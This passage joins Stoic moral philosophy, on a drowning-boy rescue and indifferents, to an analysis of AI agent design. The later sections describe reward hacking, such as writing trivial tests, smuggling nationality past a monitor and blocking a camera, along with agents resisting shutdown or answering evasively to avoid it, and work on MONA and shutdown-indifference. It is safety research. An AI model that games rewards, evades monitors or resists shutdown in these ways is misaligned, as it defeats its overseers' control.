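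Clara's training could also make her the better rescuer. Herdt (2015), in *Empathy beyond the In-Group*, contrasts two ancient ways of extending moral concern to strangers. The Stoics tried to moderate the distress people feel at someone else's suffering, while Augustine tried to strengthen people's concern for the sufferer. If the sight of the boy's face makes Anna panic, she will search badly. But she can want him to live without panicking, as ordinary lifeguards learn to do.

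After the ambulance leaves, Anna rings the hospital to find out whether he is alive. Clara has a reason to ring if she can tell the doctors how long he was under water or might learn something for next time. But she doesn't have Anna's reason, because she already knows whether she got what she wanted.

When the boy dies, Clara can say, with the good conscience Seneca describes, that she has what she wished (*On Benefits* 4.21). Seneca was writing about gratitude. He says a man who cannot repay a favour can still be fully grateful, just as a pilot is still a pilot on dry land and a trained singer is still a singer when noise drowns his voice. But the grateful man also longs to repay, and he still has a debt to discharge. A good conscience therefore doesn't excuse anyone from further effort while effort can still achieve something. Once the boy is dead, neither woman can do anything more for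 him, and only Anna still lacks something she wanted.

Anna and Clara may both visit the parents. Epictetus advised his students to sympathise with a mourner in words, and even to groan with him, but not to groan inwardly (*Handbook* 16). Clara could follow this advice and sit with the parents all night. If the parents knew what she was thinking, they would probably rather have Anna there.

### Caring about one's own caring

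Bernard Williams (2022), in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, examined the charge that people who refuse to do something terrible, although refusing leads to a worse result, are protecting their own virtue at other people's expense. The charge seems to fit Clara. It might be made against a man who will not shoot a prisoner, knowing that someone else will then shoot that prisoner and several more. Williams thought it fair only if the person cares less about other people than about being someone who cares about them. A man may likewise act out of great love for Isolde, or out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan. Any moral motive can go wrong in this way, including a utilitarian's concern for the general welfare.

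Clara wanted to have tried well. Because that aim concerns her own conduct, the drowning boy can look like an opportunity for her to achieve it.

This is an unfair description of how she thinks. Williams says that a generous man doesn't reason from the premise that he is generous, and suggests that his thoughts basically take the form "I want to help". Clara's deliberation is likewise about the boy, the cold and the nearest rope, as it should be if Cato was right that all deliberation is directed at indifferent things. Williams also considers a person who asks what a generous man would do and then does it. He finds this odd and more typical of an early stage of moral development, but not self-indulgent, because the person isn't admiring himself. That describes a Stoic beginner quite well, since Epictetus told his students to ask what Socrates or Zeno would have done.

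For Seneca, an act counts as a benefit only if the giver does it for the recipient's sake (4.29), a motive that Clara seems to lack. He also condemns the man who sits with a sick friend in the hope of a legacy (4.20). He compares him to the birds that follow a diseased animal and wait for it to fall, even though the man may do everything that a good friend would do.

Even if Clara is at the harbour for the sake of her virtue, she differs from the legacy-hunter who is at the bedside for the money. A legacy is a payment that comes afterwards, whereas virtue consists in carrying out the rescue rightly. If Seneca is right about benefits, that includes doing it for the boy's sake.

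This answers the charge about Clara's attention, but Williams thought that self-indulgence also involves misdirected *concern*. Someone who is not self-indulgent may take pleasure in thinking of how things will be if she acts, while a self-indulgent person takes pleasure in thinking that she will have expressed her own disposition. A sage feels joy at having acted well, but she can't feel the same joy at the boy's breathing, because it is not a good. Clara need not be vain, and may not think about herself all afternoon, but the only goods she can find in the rescue are her own conduct and that of the other people who helped. Williams adds that misdirected concern affects what people do. An example is the swimmer who decides too early that she has done everything she could.

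### Is compassion good only because suffering is bad?

Thomas Hurka's *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001) contains a more general argument against making virtue the only good. Hurka thinks that virtue consists in having fitting attitudes to other things that are good or bad, such as loving what is good and hating what is bad. Compassion is a way of hating another person's suffering. Against the Stoics, the argument runs:

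1. Compassion for a drowning child is a virtue.
2. It is a virtue because the child's suffering is bad.
3. So something other than vice is bad.

The Stoics rejected line 1. They classed pity as a kind of distress, and so as a passion that rests on a false judgement. In *On Clemency* (2.6), Seneca says that a sage will help people who are weeping without weeping himself, and will give his hand to the shipwrecked. He thinks a sage does everything that people who feel pity would do, but more steadily.

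Hurka's argument works just as well with "readiness to help" in place of "compassion". Readiness to help seems to be a virtue because drowning is bad for the child. The Stoics would have to say it is a virtue because it follows nature's ranking of the child's life above the child's death.

Hurka thinks golf is valuable apart from its result because it is difficult. A rescue might still have value apart from its result, but difficulty is a poor explanation of what makes a rescue good. A man who saves a child by holding out an arm may act as well as one who swims half a mile. Both actions seem to be good more because of the child than because of the effort.

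Hurka also holds that an attitude always matters less than its object, which explains why nobody should welcome a child's suffering for the compassion it will produce. The Stoics can reach the same conclusion, because pushing a child into the harbour to give Clara practice would be bad selection. But here too they depend on a providential nature. Someone who does not believe in one can use Hurka's simpler explanation, that drowning is bad for the child.

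### If losses are not evils, why is it wrong to cause them?

If Clara had gone on eating her lunch while the boy drowned, most people would say that she had wronged him. Nicholas Wolterstorff argues in *Justice* (2008) that the ancient theories of happiness leave no place for this thought. According to a review in Reformed Journal (2009), he reasons that if real happiness depends only on our own dispositions and choices, then rights, which are claims on how others treat us, cannot affect it and so serve no purpose. On such a theory, compassion may still be desirable as part of the compassionate person's happiness, but nobody owes it to other people because of their worth. Chambers (2024), in *Introducing the Issues*, argues that Wolterstorff misinterprets the Stoic and Platonic tradition. Wolterstorff is at least right that the Stoics could not explain the wrong by saying that Clara had made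 the boy's life worse.

The philosopher Claudia Card, whom Seregin quotes, makes the same point about cruelty: "if cruelty to others does them no harm, why is it wrong?" Card adds that saying cruelty harms the cruel person doesn't answer the question. For a Stoic, cruelty harms him only if it is wrong, and its wrongness is what needs explaining.

Seneca had considered a similar puzzle: whether someone who attacks a sage does him an injustice if the sage suffers no evil. Seneca said yes, because the attacker believes that pain and poverty are evils and intends to inflict them. Seregin shows that this answer has strange results for people who hold Stoic beliefs.

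| Agent | What the agent intends to cause | Verdict if only the intention counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary torturer | an evil | wrong |
| Torturer who is a convinced Stoic | something dispreferred | not wrong |
| Ordinary rescuer | a good | right |
| Clara | something preferred | not morally good |

Clara would get no credit for the rescue because she understands Stoic ethics, and a torturer who understood it equally well would be innocent.

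A better Stoic explanation appeals to human fellowship. Seneca tells of a Macedonian who took in a shipwrecked soldier and nursed him for thirty days. The soldier then asked King Philip for his host's estate, without mentioning that the host had saved his life, and Philip gave it to him. When Philip learned the truth, he returned the property and had the soldier branded. Seneca says that if Philip had let the soldier keep the estate, nobody would take in shipwrecked people. Cicero's rule against harming others for one's own gain also rests on human fellowship. *The Partial Coherence of Cicero's De officiis* (Lockwood, 2022) points out that Cicero explicitly extends the rule to foreigners.

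This account explains why torture is wrong without relying on what the torturer believes. But it makes the wrong depend on what happens to castaways and others who need protection, and a Stoic must say that their losses are not evils either. Appealing to the will of Zeus only raises again the question of why he would want people to be safe, and Seregin finds no Stoic answer to it.

He concedes to the Stoics that Card's question assumes cruelty can be wrong only because of the suffering it causes, which is a controversial moral theory. Someone who thinks an action is wrong because it breaks a divine or natural law can reject that assumption, but then the victim's pain no longer explains why the torturer must stop.

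A convinced Stoic would at least have little motive to rob anyone, since she does not think money is good. Seregin replies that she might still hurt people through neglect, because she did not care what happened to them.

### Whose losses are indifferent?

Martha Nussbaum (2001), in *Duties of Justice, Duties of Material Aid*, thinks this kind of neglect has a long history. Cicero's *On Duties* sets out strict duties of justice, which forbid assaulting or stealing from anyone anywhere. Its duties of material aid are much looser and put people outside one's own country last. Nussbaum notes that when she was writing, a child born in the United States could expect to live 76.4 years, and a child born in Sierra Leone 34.7. She suspects that Cicero could accept such differences partly because of the Stoic view that a strong person doesn't need the gifts of fortune.

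Nussbaum objects that this view cannot support the distinction between protecting people from violence and relieving their poverty. If external things do not matter, then torture and rape are no worse for the victim than poverty, and if torture matters, hunger matters too. Distinguishing between refraining from harm and spending money on aid doesn't help much either, because protecting people from assault takes courts and police, which cost money.

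Cicero's division of duties is odd when applied to the harbour, because the boy is drowning whether he was pushed or slipped. Cicero says that failing to defend someone against injustice is as bad as deserting one's parents or country, and that strict duty might apply if somebody pushed the boy in. If he slipped, he seems to fall under the duty to help strangers, which Cicero limits with some lines from the poet Ennius: showing a lost man the way is like lighting his lamp from your own, which shines no less afterwards. Lockwood defends Cicero by pointing out that this duty is universal and covers common goods such as clean water. That is true, but a swimmer who ruins her coat has already given more than the Ennius rule requires.

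The doctrine of indifferents is not to blame for all of this, because it applies to the person who could help as well as to the person who needs it. If the boy's life is not a good for him, neither is Clara's coat for her, so she can't excuse herself by saying that he would lose nothing that matters. She has to compare the selective value of the two, and a child's life has far more than a coat. On this reasoning Stoics should be unusually generous, and rich people who call poverty indifferent but keep their money are failing to apply the doctrine to their own wealth.

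The same comparison can account for urgency. A drowning child has only a few minutes, while a leaking roof can wait a few days, so a Stoic can tell which to deal with first without calling either an evil.

Nussbaum also argues that the doctrine is false, because misfortune damages the capacities the Stoics valued most, including hope, will and moral strength. She suggests that people who come through terrible losses with their characters intact probably had good luck earlier, such as loving parents and enough to eat while their minds were developing. A Stoic could accept this as one more reason to feed children. But accepting it makes it harder to maintain, as the Stoics did, that people who break under misfortune have only their own judgements to blame.

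So the doctrine can support reliable help, provided the helper accepts nature's ranking and is honest about whether she has done all she could. It also supports concern for what sort of person the boy becomes, but not Anna's concern for his life as something good for him. Suppose the hospital had confused two patients and rang a week later to say that the boy was recovering. Anna would be overjoyed. Clara had worked just as hard to save him, but as a consistent Stoic she could not count the news as good for herself or for the boy.

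## An artificial agent that values aiming rather than hitting: a worked model

A machine that worked as hard as Clara without valuing the result might be safer than one that valued it, because valuing the result gives a machine a reason to get it by any means that work. Murray (2017) made an early case for designing artificial intelligence (AI) along Stoic lines in *Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents*.

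### Murray's Stoic machines

Most earlier work on ethical AI drew on either utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, or theories of duty. Murray recommended judging an artificial agent by its internal states, never by anything outside its control, and asking whether it has traits that correspond to the Stoic virtues. One reason to examine internal states is that a very capable system under tight restrictions might cooperate only until its operators lift them.

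Murray also turned Stoic exercises into engineering advice. Where a Stoic adds "fate permitting" to a plan, the agent tracks how uncertain the plan is. Instead of rehearsing misfortunes in the morning, it works out worst cases, and instead of examining itself in the evening, it audits the day's decisions. An ideal algorithm or a human overseer replaces the sage, and the agent chooses the actions it expects the overseer to rate highly. Murray saw that an agent might cheat by disabling the part of its program that criticises its actions, or by deciding that it knows the overseer's mind better than the overseer does and approving of itself.

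The proposal ends with a decision procedure in which the agent discards any action that breaks its obligations or conflicts with the virtues, then takes the remaining action with the highest expected utility. This resembles Brennan's *Salva Virtute* model more than Cicero's archer, because results still decide among the permitted actions. More recent work does not settle what a Stoic machine would do to get a result either. *StoicLLM* (2026), on small language models tuned towards Stoicism, includes a rubric that marks a text from 1 to 5 for "Indifference to Externals", but a text can earn full marks regardless of what its author would do to win.

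### Two agents and one arrow

An invented example makes the question more definite. Nobody has built these two agents, and the numbers serve only to keep the arithmetic easy.

Each agent has one arrow and can take one of two shots. The first hits the target with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.5. Each agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the values it puts on the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

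- The *outcome agent* gets 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss.
- The *aiming agent* gets 1 for taking the shot with the highest chance of a hit and 0 for taking any other, wherever the arrow lands.

The outcome agent expects 0.7 from the first shot and 0.5 from the second. The aiming agent gets 1 from the first and 0 from the second. Both take the first shot, so a spectator could not tell them apart.

While the arrow is in the air, each agent gets the option of sliding the target into its path. Doing so makes a hit certain but reduces the agent's utility by 0.1. It raises the outcome agent's chance of a hit by 0.3, for a net gain of 0.2, so that agent moves the target. The aiming agent already has its utility of 1 and would drop to 0.9 by moving the target, so it has no reason to interfere.

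*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for whether an agent intends an outcome. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it once that action was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Alice waters her plants intending them to grow, since she would not bother if they were sure to grow anyway. The outcome agent intends to hit, because it would willingly take the second shot if that shot were certain to hit. The definition also requires the outcome to influence the agent's utility. A hit has no influence on the aiming agent's utility, so by this definition the agent intends to take the best shot but does not intend to hit.

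If the aiming agent learned beforehand that the second shot was certain to hit, it would switch to that shot, because it would now be the best one. The agent's choices closely follow the chance of a hit, although it puts no value on hits. This is much nearer to what the Stoics called selecting than to either intending a result for its own sake or ignoring it.

### Everything in one's power

Antipater's definition of the end asks for everything in one's own power. Sliding the target is in the agent's power too, but so far the aiming agent's score has covered only its choice of shot. Suppose the score covers every *policy*, meaning every complete plan of action open to the agent, and the agent gets 1 only for a policy with the highest chance of a hit. Leaving costs aside, and writing P(hit | π) for the chance of a hit under policy π:

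best π for the aiming agent = π with the highest P(hit | π) = best π for the outcome agent

The second step holds because the outcome agent's expected utility is its chance of a hit. The two agents still value different things, but they now make the same choices. Earlier, the boundary around the attempt kept the target in place, and the aiming agent's indifference to the hit had no effect by itself.

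With the cost of 0.1 put back, the scores are:

| Policy | Chance of a hit | Outcome agent | Aiming agent, scored on the shot | Aiming agent, scored on the whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shot | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Second shot | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| First shot, then move the target | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If moving the target carried a penalty of 0.4, the outcome agent would leave it alone, since 0.6 is less than 0.7. The aiming agent scored on its whole policy would still move it, because leaving it alone scores 0. So an agent that doesn't value the hit can go further to secure it than one that does. For the two to agree again, "best attempt" would have to mean the highest chance of a hit after subtracting penalties.

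Scoring the aiming agent only on its shot makes it careless, though that may seem the safest place to draw the boundary. Suppose the second shot's 0.5 chance of hitting is an average of 0.9 in still air and 0.1 in wind, which are equally likely. The first shot has a 0.7 chance in either. An agent that checks the wind can take the second shot in still air and the first in wind, which raises its chance of hitting to 0.8. If checking subtracts 0.05 from the score, the outcome agent still checks. The aiming agent scored only on its shot gets a full 1 for taking the first shot without checking, so it doesn't check, although Cato's archer surely would have.

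A good boundary would therefore include checking the wind and exclude moving the target. The probabilities can't determine this boundary, because both actions raise the chance of a hit. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, an essay that recommends virtue ethics for AI, faces the same difficulty with mathematics. A mathematician who picks up a pen is presumably doing mathematics, but it is less clear whether she is when she rides the bus to her office or buys amphetamines. An AI mathematician might open a programming console, search for new papers, or "harvest Earth for compute". The essay argues that a practice such as mathematics plausibly has natural limits that exclude harvesting Earth, but admits that the matter isn't simple. It suggests assigning resource gathering to a separate supporting practice, then points out that an AI marriage therapist on Mars could still strip the Earth to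 help one couple. It concludes that general virtues such as kindness and honesty have to govern every practice.

At its narrowest, the agent's goal would include only trying. Holguín and Lederman argue that trying is "agentially perfect", which means roughly that attempt and success always match. Anyone who tries to do something also tries to try, and cannot fail at that. A broken bow or a moving target could not stop an agent that valued only trying from getting what it values, but the agent would also have no reason to try well.

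Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, draw the boundary differently. Designers mark part of the world as "delicate" if the right reward for it is hard to specify and manipulating it could easily do harm. The agent then values each action only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. If the target's position is delicate, the agent calculates its chance of a hit as though the target were where a default action would have left it. Sliding the target then adds nothing and carries a penalty of 0.1, so the agent doesn't do it.

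This agent is an outcome agent with one causal route removed from its calculations. It still values hits, but it leaves the target alone, just as the aiming agent did. Murray's procedure gives the same result if one of the agent's obligations is not to touch the target. An agent can therefore have either restraint or indifference without the other. The method of Farquhar and colleagues is limited because the agent may still disturb the delicate part by accident. They compare the cases it suits to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure but survives clumsy handling.

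Chrysippus' runner is in a similar position, since justice forbids him to push, whatever he thinks of winning. Murray appeals to the Stoic division between what is and isn't under our control, but that division does not supply such a rule. An archer can't control whether the arrow hits the target once he has released it. A boundary based on control moves outwards as an agent becomes more capable, because the agent controls more.

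### When the stakes differ

The aiming agent also ignores how much depends on the shot. Suppose it has to deliver some letters and a patient's medicine in one afternoon, and has time to plan only one delivery carefully. A careful delivery succeeds with probability 0.7 and a hurried one with probability 0.5. If the agent scores 1 for each delivery it makes in the best way, it scores 1 whichever delivery it hurries. An outcome agent that values delivering the medicine at 100 and the letters at 1 expects 70.5 if it plans the medicine delivery carefully and 50.7 if it plans the letter delivery carefully.

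One fix is to treat the whole afternoon as a single attempt. The agent then earns the 1 only by following the best plan, which is to take care over the medicine. A Stoic would decide in much the same way, by comparing the selective value of the two deliveries before setting out.

But this helps only an agent that follows the best plan. If the plan required 1.5 in effort, the agent would do better to settle for a score of 0, and nothing in the score would make it prefer a hurried delivery to throwing the medicine in a river. The Stoics accepted something very similar when they said all wrong actions are equally wrong. In Book 4 of *On Ends*, Cicero reports their example of a skipper who is equally at fault for losing his ship whether it was carrying straw or gold. Cicero replies that if the skipper lost it through negligence, the fault is greater with the gold.

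Cicero's answer is better for machines, because they make mistakes. A designer could follow it by subtracting points in proportion to the expected value an attempt gives up compared with the best available plan. Hurrying the medicine would lose 100 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 20 points, and hurrying the letters would lose 0.2. Since the best available plan is a fixed standard, the attempt that loses the fewest points is also the one with the highest expected value. Inside its boundary, the repaired aiming agent therefore chooses as an outcome agent would. It keeps the Stoic ranking of what to select but drops the Stoic claim that mistakes have no degrees.

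### Breaking the better bow

Now let the two shots use different bows. The heavy bow hits with probability 0.7 but takes 0.2 in effort to draw, while the light bow hits with probability 0.5 and takes no effort. Either agent can break the heavy bow without effort.

| Action | Outcome agent | Aiming agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use the heavy bow | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Use the light bow | 0.5 | 0 |
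| Snap the heavy bow, then use the light one | 0.5 | 1 |

Once the heavy bow is destroyed, the light bow offers the best available shot, so the aiming agent "does its best" by using it and gets the full 1. The agent would destroy the heavy bow even if using it took only 0.01 in effort. The outcome agent never gains by destroying an option.

Eliezer Yudkowsky described a human version of this in the 2008 essay *Trying to Try*. People who aim only to have tried their best, he argued, count as "available" whatever they can spare without inconvenience, and can always invent a worse plan to prove that theirs was the best. Someone who wants to try to make a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket with the dollar left over from lunch. He thought a self-modifying AI should be different, because planning how to plan ought to bring it back to ordinary planning. That holds for an agent scored on every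 policy from the outset, but the archer with two bows shows that an agent scored only on the options it has left can go wrong even without self-deception.

A designer could fix the standard in advance by comparing the agent's shot with the best one available to it at the start. Snapping the heavy bow and using the light one would then score 0. Antipater's phrase "continually and without deviation" contains a similar safeguard, because someone who breaks a good bow to save effort has deviated. But a storm might also snap the bow, and the agent shouldn't lose points for that. The standard therefore has to exclude options lost through bad luck but still count those the agent threw away. An agent that foresaw this rule could still leave the heavy bow at home, so the attempt has to count as starting before the agent reaches the field.

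The Stoics would also object to how the model treats the 0.2 for effort. In the model, the agent cares about effort separately and trades it off against aiming well. For a Stoic, effort is at worst dispreferred, and the agent should weigh it when deciding which shot is appropriate. The heavy bow then scores 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and the light bow 0.5, so using either is a best attempt and the agent gains nothing by breaking one. This removes the motive for sabotage but doesn't give the agent a reason *against* it. To provide that reason, the score must cover breaking the bow as well as the shot.

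### Do good attempts add up?

So far the agent has had only one arrow. Now suppose a lifeguard robot can attempt many rescues and gets 1 point for each one it attempts as well as possible, whether or not the swimmer survives. Two people a month fall into the harbour, but five would if the robot greased the steps, so greasing them would earn it three more points a month. The robot also has a reason to stay switched on. Even without greasing the steps, it would earn 24 points in another year, so if resisting its operators lost it 3 points, it would still be 21 points ahead.

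*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) has a similar example, a cleaning robot that makes messes so it can earn reward for cleaning them up. Valuing good attempts instead of results does not prevent this.

Epictetus discusses the same temptation in a chapter included in *The Discourses of Epictetus with Running Commentary* (Baker, 2024). He says that Heracles would never have become Heracles without a lion, a hydra and wicked men to fight, and would have rolled himself up in a blanket and slept. Someone asks whether Heracles should then have brought a lion into his own country. Epictetus answers that this would have been "folly and madness". Baker takes the point to be that hardship is unavoidable anyway, so there is no use in imagining a world without it. That argument would not stop a robot with a tin of grease from making its own task harder.

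The Stoic doctrine that virtue does not grow with time or repetition would stop it. If many good rescues are no better than one, the robot gains nothing by greasing the steps or by serving another year. But a designer must be careful how they write this down. Suppose the robot gets 1 for a perfect lifetime record and 0 otherwise, and makes a perfect attempt 99 times in 100. Its chance of still having a perfect record after another 100 rescues is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so it would do better to switch itself off today.

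Scoring only the present act avoids this, because the robot then has no reason to create rescues or to prolong or shorten its own existence. But running and stopping are exactly tied, so any difference in score would decide between them. The robot would prefer to stop if running for another day lowered its score by 0.01, and to go on if it raised it by 0.01. The Stoics broke the tie by telling people to weigh the indifferents when deciding whether to stay alive. A robot would need something else, such as its owner's instructions.

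Even this repair works only between tasks. The doctrine about time removes an agent's reason to want more tasks, but not its reason to finish the current one. Ward and colleagues describe a robot whose job is to fetch coffee, and which resists being switched off because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were off. If the robot's present act is fetching the coffee, and the attempt includes everything that makes success more likely, then resisting is part of doing its best now.

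Other proposals limit the value of the future without removing it. *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) draws on Aristotle to argue that a machine with temperance and friendship towards humans would not want to improve itself without limit. The worked model could represent temperance as a ceiling on the robot's total score, but a ceiling of ten rescues would restrain the robot only after it had made ten. *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* proposes an agent that cultivates its own future transparency but won't deceive anyone now to become more transparent later. The Gradient proposes a formula for such cases that adds a limited value for the quality of the present act to a more tightly limited value for the quality of future acts.

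Suppose complete honesty now is worth 1 and all future honesty together is worth at most 0.3. An outright lie can then never score higher than honesty, because it scores 0 now and at most 0.3 later. But suppose an honest answer would lead the operators to switch the agent off, and a slightly evasive one, worth 0.9, would not. Evasion could then score up to 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, while honesty would score 1. The formula prevents large sacrifices of present virtue but allows small ones. A Stoic would set the value of future honesty to 0, and the agent would then answer honestly.

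### What the numbers leave out

Neither agent has anything like the concern for the boy that Anna and Clara had. Suppose a better archer arrives, whose shot would hit with a probability of 0.9, and there is time for only one arrow. The outcome agent stands aside, because 0.9 is more than 0.7. The aiming agent keeps its place, since it gets its 1 only for taking the best of its own shots. A designer could make it stand aside by adding that option to its list of possible attempts. Clara would have made way for a stronger swimmer without anyone adding the option, because she was thinking about the boy.

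The utilities represent only each agent's preferences among actions. They do not show whether anything matters to the agent, or what it attends to while it works. The model also assumes a target. The Stoics thought that nature had set theirs for good reasons, whereas here a designer picks one, presumably because she cares about the result. If her reasons change, neither agent can tell. A nurse who cares about her patient will not give him an injection if he turns out to be well. But if the target is to give the injection, both agents will give it anyway, one because it values the injection and the other because it values a good attempt at giving it.

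## AI systems trained for good process or for indifference to outcomes

A designer wrote the scores for both agents in the worked model. Language models instead acquire their dispositions in training, much of it by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make well-rewarded behaviour more common. The algorithm normally gives early actions credit for later rewards, so the system can learn plans that are rewarded only at the end.

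Researchers have proposed several ways to train a system to care less about outcomes. Depending on the proposal, the system becomes indifferent to the result, to whatever happens after its current step, or to being switched off.

### Marks for the shot before the arrow lands

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents. Much like Murray's Stoic machine, such an agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after long reflection. The agent is indifferent to the result, and looks for a cure only as far as its overseer would approve.

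Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Hacks that take several steps are especially hard to catch, because an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it changes what the algorithm maximises at each step:

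- Ordinary training: the reward for this step, plus all the rewards expected later.
- MONA: the reward for this step, plus the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later.

A MONA archer would have a coach who marks only what the archer does before the arrow lands, so the hit itself earns nothing. The coach gives marks for checking the wind, because its purpose is clear, but none for sliding the target. The coach's judgement therefore distinguishes the two actions, which the probabilities in the worked model could not do. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control anything after its current step. It still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by persuading the coach to give higher marks.

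The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and was then rewarded for writing code that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same right answer. Its code did well on these but badly on a better set of tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model's code scored lower on its own tests and higher on the held-back ones.

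In another environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised mentions of nationality. With ordinary training, the model rarely triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without using nationality, because it had learned to convey nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the model wrote a summary describing a very low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote a summary with a warning about an extremely low margin. With MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality, and the score was about the best possible without it.

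The last environment was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed in and lost 0.01 for each step, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. If pushing in one box as intended takes 10 steps, the agent earns 0.9. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box and then pushes both boxes in might take 30 steps and earn 1.7. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

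The researchers designed all three environments to reward cheating, and in the programming task they prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The results are therefore little guide to how often such cheating happens elsewhere. But they are good evidence that the longer planning horizon caused it here, because nothing else differed between the two kinds of training.

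The cheating came back when approval depended on results. In a variation on the loan task, a frozen copy of the model decided on the loan, and each summary's approval came from checking that decision. The model learned to get nationality past the copy. So the overseer has to judge whether a step looks sensible before seeing how it turns out.

MONA doesn't help prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering a user in a single reply. It also removes only the incentive to cheat that training would otherwise provide. Farquhar and colleagues point out that if developers have given a system a character of its own, it may pursue reward hacks that this training never encouraged.

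### Compensation for being stopped

Other researchers have tried to make the agent indifferent to interruption without changing its interest in results. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues proposed four conditions for a "corrigible" agent, which Thorstad (2026) lists in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The agent should let its programmers alter it or turn it off, not deceive or manipulate them, tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve the programmers' control as the system changes.

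Soares and colleagues examined an earlier idea of Stuart Armstrong's, *utility indifference*, which compensates the agent for being stopped. Let N be the value the agent expects from a plan if it keeps running, S the value it expects if its operators stop it, and p the chance that they do. An ordinary agent values the plan at (1 − p)N + pS. Now add a payment of N − S whenever the operators stop the agent:

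(1 − p)N + p(S + N − S) = N

The chance of being stopped no longer enters the calculation. Suppose a warehouse robot can either recount all the stock or tidy one aisle in the morning. The recount is worth 10 if the robot finishes by evening and nothing if its operators stop it at noon. Tidying the aisle is worth 4 whether or not they stop it. There is a 0.9 chance that they will stop it at noon. The robot can jam the stop button, which subtracts 1 from the total value but cuts that chance to 0.1.

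| Plan | Worth if it runs on | Worth if stopped at noon | Ordinary agent | Compensated agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recount the stock | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Tidy an aisle | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Jam the button, then recount | 9 | −1 | 8 | 9 |

The ordinary agent jams the stop button, while the compensated agent leaves it alone, as intended. But it starts a recount that it will probably never finish, whereas a sensible worker who expected to be sent home at noon would tidy the aisle instead. The compensated agent also fails the condition about repairs, because it would not spend even 0.01 on mending a broken stop button.

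### No preference about how long to run

Elliott Thornley's work starts from a theorem about when an agent will leave its shutdown button alone. Thornley made six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning, most of them standard in decision theory. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed, it will try to stop anyone from pressing it. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to press the button itself. So it will leave the button alone only if it has no preference either way.

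Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. For example, the agent prefers a good day's work to a bad day's work, and a good morning's work to a bad morning's work, but has no preference between a morning's work and a day's work.

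Having no preference between two options is different from finding them equally good. Someone who likes tea and coffee equally will take the tea if it comes with a free biscuit, but someone who can't rank a career in music against a career in law will probably still be unable to rank them after the law firm offers another £10 a year. A lack of preference can therefore persist despite small differences that would have broken the lifeguard robot's exact tie between running and stopping.

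Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent of this kind maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. The warehouse robot would then leave the button alone, because jamming it lowers its score by 1 whether or not the operators stop the robot. But like the compensated agent, it may plan badly. If it gives the two lengths equal weight, recounting scores 5 and tidying scores 4, so it starts the recount.

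Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents of this kind in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, using small grids where the agents could collect coins and delay their own shutdown. The reward for a run shrank if the agent kept choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned the best strategy under this rule, which was to vary the length at random and collect as many coins as possible in each run.

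A larger follow-up, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether this carried over to grids the agents had not seen. Agents trained with each of two algorithms scored 0.74 out of 1 for usefulness, and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality about length. Their usefulness scores were 11 and about 18 per cent higher than those of agents trained with a conventional reward. The team also trained language models, but in October 2026 it reported that the order of the options had partly caused some of those results. When it reran the experiments with larger models and shuffled options, the models again behaved usefully and neutrally in new contexts.

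The gain in usefulness is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out drawbacks to neutrality. Usefulness here measures how well an agent does *given* the length of its run, so an agent that shuts down early and collects every coin it can reach in that time scores perfectly, even if it could have collected more by staying on.

An agent can also stop when asked without being indifferent. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks something up on a walk and drops it when his owner tells him to. The dog would rather eat it, but his preference changes once his owner speaks. In this respect a Stoic is more like the dog than like Thornley's agent. A Stoic normally selects a longer life over a shorter one, but drops that aim on learning that he is fated to die sooner, as in Chrysippus' saying about illness.

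The archer's target shows how far apart these proposals are.

| Approach | What the system is indifferent to | Will it pay a little to slide the target? | Will it pay a little to mend a stop button? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agent | the result itself | if the overseer would approve | if the overseer would approve |
| MONA | whatever happens after the current step | if the slide itself earns reward or approval | if the repair itself earns reward or approval |
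| Utility indifference | being stopped | yes | no |
| Thornley's proposal | how long it runs | yes | no |

Methods for making an AI system indifferent to interruption do not make it any less attached to achieving its goal. An approval-directed agent is closer to Cato's archer but, unlike the archer, it values its overseer's approval.

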